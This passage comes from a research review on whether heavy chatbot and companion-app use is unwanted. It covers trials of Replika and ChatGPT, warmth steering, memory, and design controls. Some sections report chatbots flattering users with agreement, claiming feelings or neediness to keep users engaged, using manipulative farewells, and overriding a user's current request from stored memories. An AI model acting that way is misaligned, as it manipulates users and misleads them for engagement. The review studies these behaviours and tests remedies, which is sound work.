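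In the same August post, Altman made an exception for unwanted use, writing that it is bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to. So even people who would let adults decide how much to use a chatbot need some way to tell when heavy use is not a choice.

### Replika against word games

If companion chatbots easily turned ordinary people into compulsive users, people who used one for a few weeks should find it hard to stop. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested this with 183 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned participants either to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days or to spend the same time playing the New York Times's Wordle, Connections and Mini Crossword.

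Participants sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, and both groups did it about 6.6 days a week. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished the study. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships and belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

The groups did differ on one measure, the desire to connect. After one and two weeks, the Replika group averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions were about whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A higher score could mean that Replika had made people more sociable, or that it had left them wanting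 something it didn't provide.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and mostly thought the effects were good. The researchers found no sign that more vulnerable participants, such as those with low self-esteem or mental health conditions, reported larger effects than the rest.

Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued without being paid. Sixty-five people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial, and 26 were still playing at the time of the survey. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept chatting, and six were still doing so when surveyed.

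Missing replies can't explain this result. Among those who finished, 13 people in the Replika group and 12 in the word-game group didn't answer. Even if all 13 had kept using Replika and all 12 had given up word games, the shares who continued would be 35% for Replika and 52% for word games.

This is good evidence that a companion app doesn't quickly hook most people who are asked to try one. It is much weaker evidence about people who go looking for a companion, for three reasons.

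The participants were paid volunteers who hadn't sought out Replika, so they may not have wanted the same things from it as a lonely person who chooses to download it. The researchers had also asked them not to share sensitive information, which could have kept the conversations shallow.

The trial was also too small to rule out a rare problem. Suppose that 1% of people who try a companion come to use it compulsively. The Replika group, which 78 people finished, would still have about a 46% chance (0.99 to the power of 78) of containing no such person. De Freitas attributes 28 million active users to Character.AI, and 1% of them would be 280,000 people.

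Finally, people can keep doing something even though they are able to stop. Someone who does the crossword every morning for twenty years may be entirely happy about it. The follow-up shows which activity people returned to more, but some of the 14 who kept using Replika and some of the 40 word-game players might have wished they hadn't.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The other large trial seems to point the opposite way. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end.

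The researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 people to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. People typed, spoke to a professional, reserved voice, or spoke to a warmer, more expressive one. They either chose their own topics or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events had shaped technology).

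The table shows how long people in each condition talked and how they compared at the end, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. It compares the voices with text, and the set topics with free choice.

| Condition | Average minutes a day | How people compared at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Baseline for the two voices |
| Reserved voice | 5.56 | Less lonely, less dependent, less problematic use |
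| Expressive voice | 6.16 | Less lonely, less dependent, less problematic use |
| Free choice of topic | 6.02 | Baseline for the two kinds of prompt |
| Personal prompts | 5.12 | Lonelier, but less dependent and less problematic use |
| Impersonal prompts | 4.92 | More dependent among people who talked for longer |

These differences were small, and the advantages of voice faded among people who used it most. Heavy users of the reserved voice socialised less with other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Adjusting for time can also distort the comparison, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

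Across all nine conditions, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change or whether something else did, such as the season or the holidays. The main advantage of the much smaller Replika trial is that it included a comparison group without a chatbot.

Most participants also showed few signs of a problem. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.20 for problematic use, where the minimum was 1.

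Participants who talked for longer each day tended to have worse results on all four main measures: loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. But these are only correlations, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Long conversations may have made people more dependent, or people may have talked for longer because they were already isolated or were going through a bad month.

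*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports further analysis of the trial that gives some support to both explanations. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. Longer use was more strongly correlated with a later fall in socialising, at −0.22, or about 5% of the variation. Prior isolation therefore explains little of the pattern by itself, but something that changed during the month, such as a breakup, could still have both increased people's use and reduced their socialising.

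Two other features of the trial make the link with dependence hard to interpret. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the starting scores already included any effect of that week. And of the 2,539 people they recruited, only 981 (39%) completed the study. Some people may have dropped out because they disliked ChatGPT, and others because they found it was taking up too much of their time.

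A better experiment would randomise how much time people spend chatting. Researchers could ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty, or offer an effective self-set limit to a random half of heavy users. If dependence fell among those offered the limit, time would be at least part of the cause of dependence.

### Emotional use is concentrated in a few people

Phang and colleagues also studied how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. Without any person reading the conversations, they ran automated classifiers over more than three million of them to look for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, or ChatGPT calling a user by a pet name.

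The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 English-speaking heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for signs of emotional use. Regular emotional use appeared mainly in the top tenth, and for a small number of people, some of the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

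Emotional use didn't usually escalate either. Among people with at least 14 days of use, signs of it mostly became less common or stayed level over the study, though they increased for a small group.

These findings support the view that heavy use and emotional use are different, but they can't show how much of either is unwanted. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their day every evening may be glad to have it, while a student who hates how often they ask it for answers wouldn't trigger any of the classifiers. The analysis also can't show whether ChatGPT encouraged the emotional conversations or whether these people would have started them anyway.

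Concentration strengthens the objection to limiting everyone's use. Suppose a compulsory cap of an hour a day would affect 100 of every 1,000 users, and 20 of those 100 want to use the chatbot less. The other 80 would lose time they wanted. The cap would do more good than harm only if each of the 20 gained, on average, more than four times as much as each of the 80 lost. An optional limit that helped only ten of the 20 would do half as much good while taking no time from the 80.

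People who can't cut down can still matter a great deal even if they are few. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots with drugs, which many people take for recreation without becoming addicted but which destroy other people's lives. The comparison overstates what researchers know about chatbots, but the argument from numbers does leave out how much each person gains or loses. Someone who is losing sleep and may lose their job could easily gain more than four times as much from a limit as a contented user loses. And if only one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users wanted to cut down and couldn't, that would still be a million people.

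### What people who feel dependent report

A company that can't judge from total time might look at other patterns of use. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults' feelings of dependence on a chatbot correlated more strongly with how often they used it (0.53) and how much their use had grown (0.35) than with how long their sessions lasted (0.17).

Some laws require a notice after three hours. The researchers don't think their results justify changing these laws yet, but they suggest that lawmakers also consider how often people use a chatbot. A sharp rise in how often someone opens the chatbot may be a reason for designers to ask how that person feels about it. The rise alone isn't evidence of a problem, since someone who starts a new job may suddenly need a chatbot ten times a day.

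Milton and colleagues also asked how 15 aspects of a chatbot's design, including its speed, price, memory and how much it behaves like a person, affected people's use. Only validation or support for the user's thoughts and feelings clearly separated people who called themselves dependent from the rest. People who felt dependent typically said it made them use a chatbot somewhat more, while the others said it made almost no difference.

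The other 14 aspects may also have had an effect. The researchers counted only large differences, to avoid being misled by chance across so many comparisons. The dependent group gave higher typical ratings to several other features, including speed and memory, but those differences were too small to count. People may also be poor judges of what keeps them coming back. Still, the result is a reason to look at flattery and automatic agreement in general assistants, since hardly anyone in the study used a chatbot for companionship.

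Two of the nonsignificant results are more of a problem for anyone who wants to detect unwanted use. The survey asked whether people had tried and failed to spend less time on chatbots, and whether chatbots interfered with school, work or social life. The typical answer was the lowest on the scale in both groups, including among people who called themselves dependent. Other samples gave very different results. Vasiliu cites a survey of undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down.

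One explanation is that many of the young Americans who felt dependent on chatbots were content to be, much as people depend on their glasses. But some of their comments suggest that the questions missed some failures of self-regulation. One participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided. Doing this doesn't take much time, and the participant may never have thought of it as something to cut down.

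### Three questions a designer could ask

The best way to find out whether someone's use matches their own goals is to ask them. A company could put three questions to users about the past month:

1. Have you often wished afterwards that you had stopped sooner, or hadn't started?
2. Have you tried to use the chatbot less, or differently, and failed?
3. Has it replaced something you would rather have done, such as sleeping, seeing friends or doing your own thinking?

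None of the questions is about time, and any one of them can mislead on its own. Someone may feel regret, or have tried to cut down, only because their partner disapproves of chatbots. Someone else may miss an evening with friends once and think nothing of it. A reasonable rule would be to treat two yeses as a sign of unwanted use. The words "or differently" and "your own thinking" are there for people like Milton and colleagues' participant, whose problem was handing over work rather than staying too long.

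Suppose a retired translator spends four hours a day with a companion app, mostly practising Japanese with a character who runs a noodle shop. She rarely wishes she had stopped sooner. When her sister came to stay, she cut back to ten minutes a day without difficulty. The app has replaced television, which she doesn't miss. She answers no to all three questions, so the company should leave her alone, even though she uses a chatbot for far longer each day than anyone in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

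Suppose a student uses a general assistant for about 12 minutes a day. He wants to become a better writer and has decided three times to write his own first drafts. Each time, he looked at the blank page for a few minutes, then asked the assistant for an opening paragraph, and then for the rest. He regretted it when he handed the essay in. He answers yes to all three questions, although no session reminder or daily budget would affect him. He might benefit from a setting he can turn on for essays that makes the assistant comment on his drafts but not write them, and that he can't turn off until the next day.

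Real cases can fall between these two. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol of his, and spent about two hours a day with them. That is half as long as the translator spends, but his sleep and work suffered and he was under considerable stress. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who behaved like caring sisters, and he improved over the next ten days. One case can't show that the change of characters caused the improvement, but it suggests that a person in trouble may not have to give up the chatbot.

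A company would do better to ask the questions around noon the day after a conversation, because people in the middle of a good one are likely to play down how tired they will be the next day. It should ask a random sample of all its users, because a survey of only the heaviest users would miss the student. It could then ask people more often when their use is rising quickly.

The answers should lead only to an offer of help, such as a self-set limit or a change in how the chatbot behaves. If the translator misread a question and received an offer she didn't need, she could dismiss it in a few seconds, whereas a lockout would take away something she values. People can also lie in their answers or fail to see the problem. A company that earns more from frequent use has little reason to look hard for customers who want less of its product, so an independent survey would be more credible.

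Nobody has tested these questions as a set, but a company could do so cheaply by offering a self-set limit to a random half of the people who answered yes to at least two of them. If the questions work, many of those offered a limit should accept it and keep it, and a month later that half should report less regret than the other half.

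## Whether a warm persona and memory make it harder to stop

Someone who wants to use a companion app less may keep returning because of the character. The company could try to help by changing how the character behaves or what it remembers, but people disagree about whether that would work.

One side thinks people struggle to stop because they form a bond with the chatbot, created by its memory and by persona persistence, meaning that it keeps the same character, voice and manner over time. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people may come to feel they have deeper relationships with AI as it becomes more personalised. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds that someone who has spent years telling a chatbot about their troubles would have to start again with any other, which makes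 leaving hard psychologically as well as practically.

Others think that memory and a steady character mainly save people effort and improve the chatbot's help. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports that people who use chatbots for their mental health see forgetting between sessions as one of the main shortcomings. Someone who described their divorce on Monday doesn't want to describe it again on Thursday. On this view, memory could even shorten conversations, because people get to the point sooner.

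Memory could make it both easier and harder to stop, because "stopping" can mean closing a chat for the night, opening the app less often or giving it up for good. People may find it easier to close a chat when they know a half-finished story will still be there tomorrow, but harder to delete their account if they would lose two years of stories.

### How researchers varied a chatbot's warmth

The best evidence about persona comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. This is behaviour that builds a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings, talking about itself and showing interest in the user coming back.

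Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how strongly the model sought a relationship with users. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to one layer's output to push the model towards a trait. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely.

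They could then set the strength of the behaviour by multiplying the vector by a number, λ. The chatbot was most sociable and personal at +1, cold and formal at −1, and the unmodified model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of following it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

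In the main trial, which ran in spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

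### Less appeal, more sadness at parting

The table compares the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). All ratings are out of 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold, on average | What happened over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap did not change significantly |
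| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | The feeling faded for everyone, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress" and treat it as a sign of wanting. It rose while the appeal of the warm versions fell, so wanting increased as liking decreased.

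The pattern is real but modest. At the end of the month, participants still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones. The gap narrowed partly because ratings of the cold versions rose by about 0.2 points a session. The study measured separation distress with a single question, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of it may have been ordinary regret that a paid and mostly enjoyable study was ending.

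The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end, participants could finish at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm chatbot, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly overall.

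Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a moderate strength, around 0.5. At full strength, the chatbot put people off, perhaps because it claimed feelings and experiences that they didn't expect from software.

Ordinary chatbots were already close to this peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot set to a strength of 0.28. A company that tests small increases in warmth and keeps whatever users prefer would therefore tend to move towards the strength that produces the most attachment.

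### One extra case in every 23 people

The averages hide differences between people, so the researchers also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependency is forming.

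To show how much warmth added, they used the "number needed to harm". This is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise. It is 1 divided by the difference between two risks:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Suppose 10% of people who take a drug get headaches, compared with 6% of people who take a placebo. The difference is 4 percentage points, so one extra person gets a headache for every 25 who take the drug.

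For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed it, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one. There, one more person showed the pattern for every 11, which implies about 27% compared with about 18%.

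"Harm" is a strong word for these cases, because the classification depended only on the direction of each change, however small. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their liking fell from 80 to 79 would count. The comparison is also with a deliberately cold chatbot, which few companies would sell, so making an ordinary chatbot slightly less warm would probably prevent fewer cases than one in 23.

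Although people wanted the warm chatbots more, after four weeks they were no better off than people with cold ones in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, not significant). Warm chatbots lifted people's mood more than cold ones did right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics.

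The trial did not measure whether anyone failed to stop. The researchers fixed the length of each session and paid people to come back the next day. Kirk and colleagues measured how much people wanted the chatbot, but someone who wants another conversation may still stop. The experiments on manipulative farewells did time how long people stayed after saying goodbye. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which also concluded that research so far has not shown either true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

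### What memory added in the trials

For half of the participants in the four-week trial, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and their feelings. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, these participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the other half.

But memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did shift ratings of the chatbot from tool towards friend by about three points, though warmth shifted them by more than 14. Memory also made the chatbot seem about four and a half points more conscious.

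One possible reason is that people may mistake a chatbot's warmth and apparent interest in them for memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated its replies as 13.2 points more tailored to them than those with a cold version did.

In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly. They asked people to spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days getting relationship advice from a chatbot, and 992 people finished. One group's chatbot received a growing summary of their earlier sessions. A second group's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. A control group's chatbot received no background information about them.

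People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whichever version they had. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire profile, and none of the differences was significant. Repeated conversation therefore mattered more than personalisation. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one.

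Memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details in the transcripts rose faster over the week in the memory group than in the control group. The memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. If the result holds up, people using a chatbot with memory could build up a shared history with it faster than they realise.

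After five days, people in the memory group felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing, but mostly not in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more human and so makes a better substitute for people. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the control group's chatbot had none.

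A third experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), varied the assistant's warmth and its references to the user's background. Neither detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant's advice. But someone can ignore a chatbot's advice and still talk to it for hours, so this result doesn't show whether either feature makes it harder to stop.

Some evidence also suggests that memory improves a chatbot's help without leading people to use it more. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a support chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and corrections. Over 14 days, participants rated its guidance as increasingly helpful and wrote shorter messages, but they didn't open it more often. The messages may have become shorter because memory saved people effort, but they could also mean that people were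 getting bored. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot without memory, so it can't show that memory caused any of these results.

### What teenagers write about shared history

In accounts from people with long chatbot relationships, memory and persona play a much larger role. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. An AI model had judged that teenagers probably wrote the posts, but nobody verified their ages. The paper paraphrases the quotations to protect the writers' privacy.

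Some of these users worked hard to preserve their shared past with characters. One kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. A third was so attached that losing access felt unbearable, and kept paying for a subscription.

For others, the character's manner mattered as much as its memory. One user wanted a familiar character back with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Another thought they could rebuild a character on a different service, but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. A file of old messages would presumably be little comfort to these users, and an update that changes a persona can distress them even if their chat history survives.

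The researchers identify three things that can make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship: it responds to what the user has just said, seems to share a past with them, and seems to be someone in particular. Some users felt guilty about leaving their companions, and one felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. In an earlier study of teenagers' posts by Namvarpour and colleagues, one teenager who had quit Character.AI felt they had abandoned the characters.

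Adults describe the appeal of memory in similar terms. Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026). One said that a character who remembered things unprompted felt like a real person. Another liked being asked whether an earlier batch of jasmine had dried yet, because the companion was returning to a shared activity without announcing that it remembered.

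But memory also annoyed these users. One woman's companion remembered that she had been low two days earlier and asked whether she was all right while she was happily singing karaoke. Another user's companion interrupted a life-or-death scene in a story to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. Such intrusions could make a companion easier to stop using.

None of this evidence shows how often shared history keeps people from stopping. The Reddit researchers selected posts partly by searching for words that linked attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, so their sample includes few people without problems. Someone struggling to leave may also blame the shared history when loneliness or habit is the stronger reason.

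### Why short trials might miss the bond

The trials and the personal accounts cover very different amounts of conversation, so they conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the four-week trial had 21 sessions of five to ten minutes, or three and a half hours at most. Those in the five-day trial had about an hour and a half. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. At ten seconds each, even 20,000 messages would take about 56 hours.

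People also have little to lose after a short history with a chatbot. After five days of set topics, it might remember that someone argues with their brother, but after two years it might hold the only record of a long story that someone wrote with it, or of how they got through a bereavement. If memory makes it harder to leave for good because people would lose this history, it would have little effect in its first month, and a trial that ends for everyone on the same day would not detect the effect.

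Whether people choose a chatbot or are assigned one also matters. In both trials, the researchers chose the chatbot and restricted the topics, and participants could not pick its name or personality. In the five-day trial, they also instructed the chatbot to keep people to the day's subject. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, in a 28-day trial with ChatGPT, emotional support was better only for people who had chosen it.

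One study suggests that assigned chatbots are better substitutes for people's own companions than they might seem. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI and had them talk once a week to a plain chatbot with no name or backstory. At first they rated it quite differently from their own companions, but the ratings began to converge from the third week.

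This finding is a reason not to dismiss every trial that assigns people a chatbot. It also suggests that people can form similar impressions without a carefully designed character. But the participants already had companion chatbots, and how they saw those companions predicted how they saw the new chatbot. People without that experience might have responded differently. Only 84 of the 110 participants took part in the fourth week, and those who disliked the plain chatbot may have been the most likely to leave. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with every participant, so the study can't show whether memory helped.

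There is fairly good evidence that a warm persona makes people want a chatbot more, but only weak evidence that a month or less of memory adds much to this. Whether years of memory make a chatbot harder to leave is still an open question, and the personal accounts are a good reason to investigate it.

### Memory and persona controls

Several design changes would be useful even if memory turns out to matter little, so designers don't have to wait for an answer. The table lists five of these changes and what researchers have tested.

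| Design choice | How it might help someone stop | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the user can see, pause and delete | They can loosen the bond without losing everything at once | How it affects ratings and disclosure, but not stopping |
| Memory of tasks but not intimacies | Useful help continues without a growing personal history | Nothing directly |
| Recalling the user's own limit | Their plan comes back to mind when they need it | AI judges have rated a general procedure for using memories |
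| A less warm default | They feel less drawn to return | Liking, wanting and well-being over four weeks, but not time spent |
| Separate characters | They can give up a companion and keep an assistant | Nothing directly |

A chatbot could let users see, pause and delete what it remembers about them. People currently decide little of what a general assistant remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries studied without any detectable request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, about 95% of 7,051 memory updates. A visible list would at least show people how much history they were building up. It might also be good for business, since research cited in *What should AI forget?* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot with memory more highly when they could see the memory, and less highly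 when they couldn't.

However, a delete button may not weaken a user's bond with a chatbot. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 116 participants (32.8%) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, let them confide more deeply and honestly. People should still be able to delete what they confide, but a company shouldn't treat the button as a way to reduce use.

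Pausing the chatbot's memory is more promising for someone who is unsure about leaving. The chatbot would keep its memories but stop using them, so the person could try a week without the shared history before deciding whether to erase it. A downloadable copy would help those who stay mainly to preserve a story. Someone who has decided to leave needs a way to erase everything at once, because deleting hundreds of memories one by one means reliving the relationship.

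A general assistant could remember a user's tasks and preferences but forget intimate details. For example, it could remember that a woman is applying for nursing jobs and prefers short answers, but forget that she cried about her former boyfriend. One of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar and had started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of a new task. The two kinds of memory are sometimes hard to separate, since the breakup may be why she is looking for work in another city. Forgetting personal details would also make the chatbot worse at emotional support, so people who want that support should be able to turn personal memory on.

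Anthropic seems to share part of the concern. In *Designed in the Wrong Way*, the blogger valethrum quotes what appear to be Anthropic's memory instructions for Claude as of June 2026. They tell Claude that memories can create an illusion of a deeper relationship than the facts justify. The blog is a weak source, and the quotation doesn't show whether the instruction affects users.

A chatbot that reminds people of a bedtime they set might treat an old wish as a current one. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its picture of a user override the user's present instruction without permission. This happened to one of Guo and colleagues' participants when she asked for something iced on a hot day and her AI companion told her not to have anything cold.

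Someone who asks for a reminder has given permission for it, but the permission should have an end date, such as "weeknights until my exam on 12 June". Otherwise, they may have to persuade the chatbot to stop reminding them after the exam is over.

Guo and colleagues used their interviews to develop a procedure that covers some of this. Before using a memory, the chatbot checks whether it is still valid, whether the user has permitted its use, whether it adds anything, whether the moment is right and how much of it to use. The chatbot then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it or asks the user first. Two AI judges preferred replies written this way, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points in 400 comparisons. No users have rated the replies, and the procedure wasn't designed to help people stop.

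**A less warm default** is the best-tested option, and the main trial suggests that users lose little with it. People rated the cold versions as just as helpful as the warm ones and came to like them more over time. Less warmth could also make answers more reliable. In tests without participants, the model's rate of flattering agreement rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the researchers increased the strength of the warmth from −1.5 to 1.5. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar research in *Nature*, in which models trained to be warm made more mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

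The coldest setting is not the best one, though, because 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to that chatbot felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% at any other setting. A polite, neutral manner seems a sensible default for a general assistant, with a warmer one available to people who ask for it. A neutral default makes less sense in a companion app, where customers are paying for warmth, but the designer could still leave out claims that the character is lonely or otherwise needs the user.

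A general assistant usually has one persona for everything, so a man who asks for a soup recipe hears from the same "friend" who comforted him last night. A company could instead split these roles between an assistant and a companion with different names, voices and memories. He could then lock the companion after 10 p.m., or delete it, and still get recipes from the assistant.

Starting new conversations isn't enough to prevent attachment. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* quotes a user who became attached to one particular bot across dozens of separate chats. If each chat started afresh, the character held this person's attention without much shared history. Using separate characters could also backfire, since each additional companion may give someone another reason to come back. The separation is meant to keep useful tasks away from the companion, so a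 company shouldn't use it as an excuse to offer more companions.

### A trial that would settle the dispute

A decisive trial would directly measure stopping among people who chose their chatbot, and would last long enough for them to build up a history with it. It would begin by asking new users of a companion app how much time they wanted to spend on it each day. The company would then randomly turn memory on or off for each person and, separately, randomly give the character a warm or neutral manner. For six months, people could chat as long as they liked, and they would not be paid to chat.

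The main result would be how often people went over their chosen time and whether they regretted it the next day. People could revise that time once a month, so that someone who had come to value longer conversations wouldn't count as failing. To measure how hard it is to leave a companion, as well as how hard it is to close a chat, the researchers would end the study by asking everyone to give up the app for two weeks and recording how many managed it.

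If shared history with a chatbot makes it harder for people to stop, those whose chatbot has memory should go over their limits more often as the months pass, and more of them should fail to stay away for two weeks. If memory mainly saves effort, they should spend fewer minutes on each task and go over their limits no more often than people whose chatbot has no memory. Memory might also make no difference to daily use but a large difference to whether people manage the two-week break, in which case both views would be partly right.

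The trial would need to be large. Suppose 20% of people whose chatbot has no memory fail to stay away, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among those whose chatbot has memory, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 1,100 people in each group. The same trial could also test the effect of warmth, since half of each group would have a chatbot with a warm character.

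Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to using AI assistants. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about companion chatbots, but the study shows that researchers can randomise people's real chatbot use and reasonably ask for a two-week break.

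Only the company that runs a popular app could easily vary its chatbot's memory and manner, and it might not want to publish the results. An independent group could run the trial on its own chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did, but it would have to attract people who wanted a companion and keep the service running for months. If some participants had grown attached, the researchers should let them keep their conversations and give them plenty of notice before turning the chatbot off.

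## What happened when companion apps imposed limits or removed companions

Companies have taken companions away from large numbers of users, sometimes overnight. These users had not agreed to it, unlike volunteers whom researchers might ask to give up a chatbot for two weeks. Most of what is known about limits set by someone other than the user comes from these episodes.

People who favour outside limits think the users who most need to stop are the least likely to manage it alone. In January 2026, Sofi argued in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* that disclosure rules rest on the false assumption that people can stop using a companion as they would other software. He thinks regulators have to change the design if companies build chatbots to create dependence. Outside limits also apply to naive users, who never set their own.

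Opponents reply that such limits take away the control people were supposed to gain over their own use. Even limits that users choose can provoke resistance. Losing a companion altogether can cause grief and push people to an app with fewer safeguards.

Both sides could be right about different users. The dispute depends on whether people who wanted to stop end up using chatbots less overall, how much distress the limit causes and for how long, and how much contented users lose.

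### Replika, February 2023

In early February 2023, Luka, the company that makes Replika, removed erotic role-play from its companions without warning users. Companions that had been affectionate for months began to deflect or change the subject, including with people who had paid for a romantic relationship. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

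Luka left every companion in place, with its name, appearance and chat history, but many users wrote that their partner was gone. Volunteer moderators on Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services.

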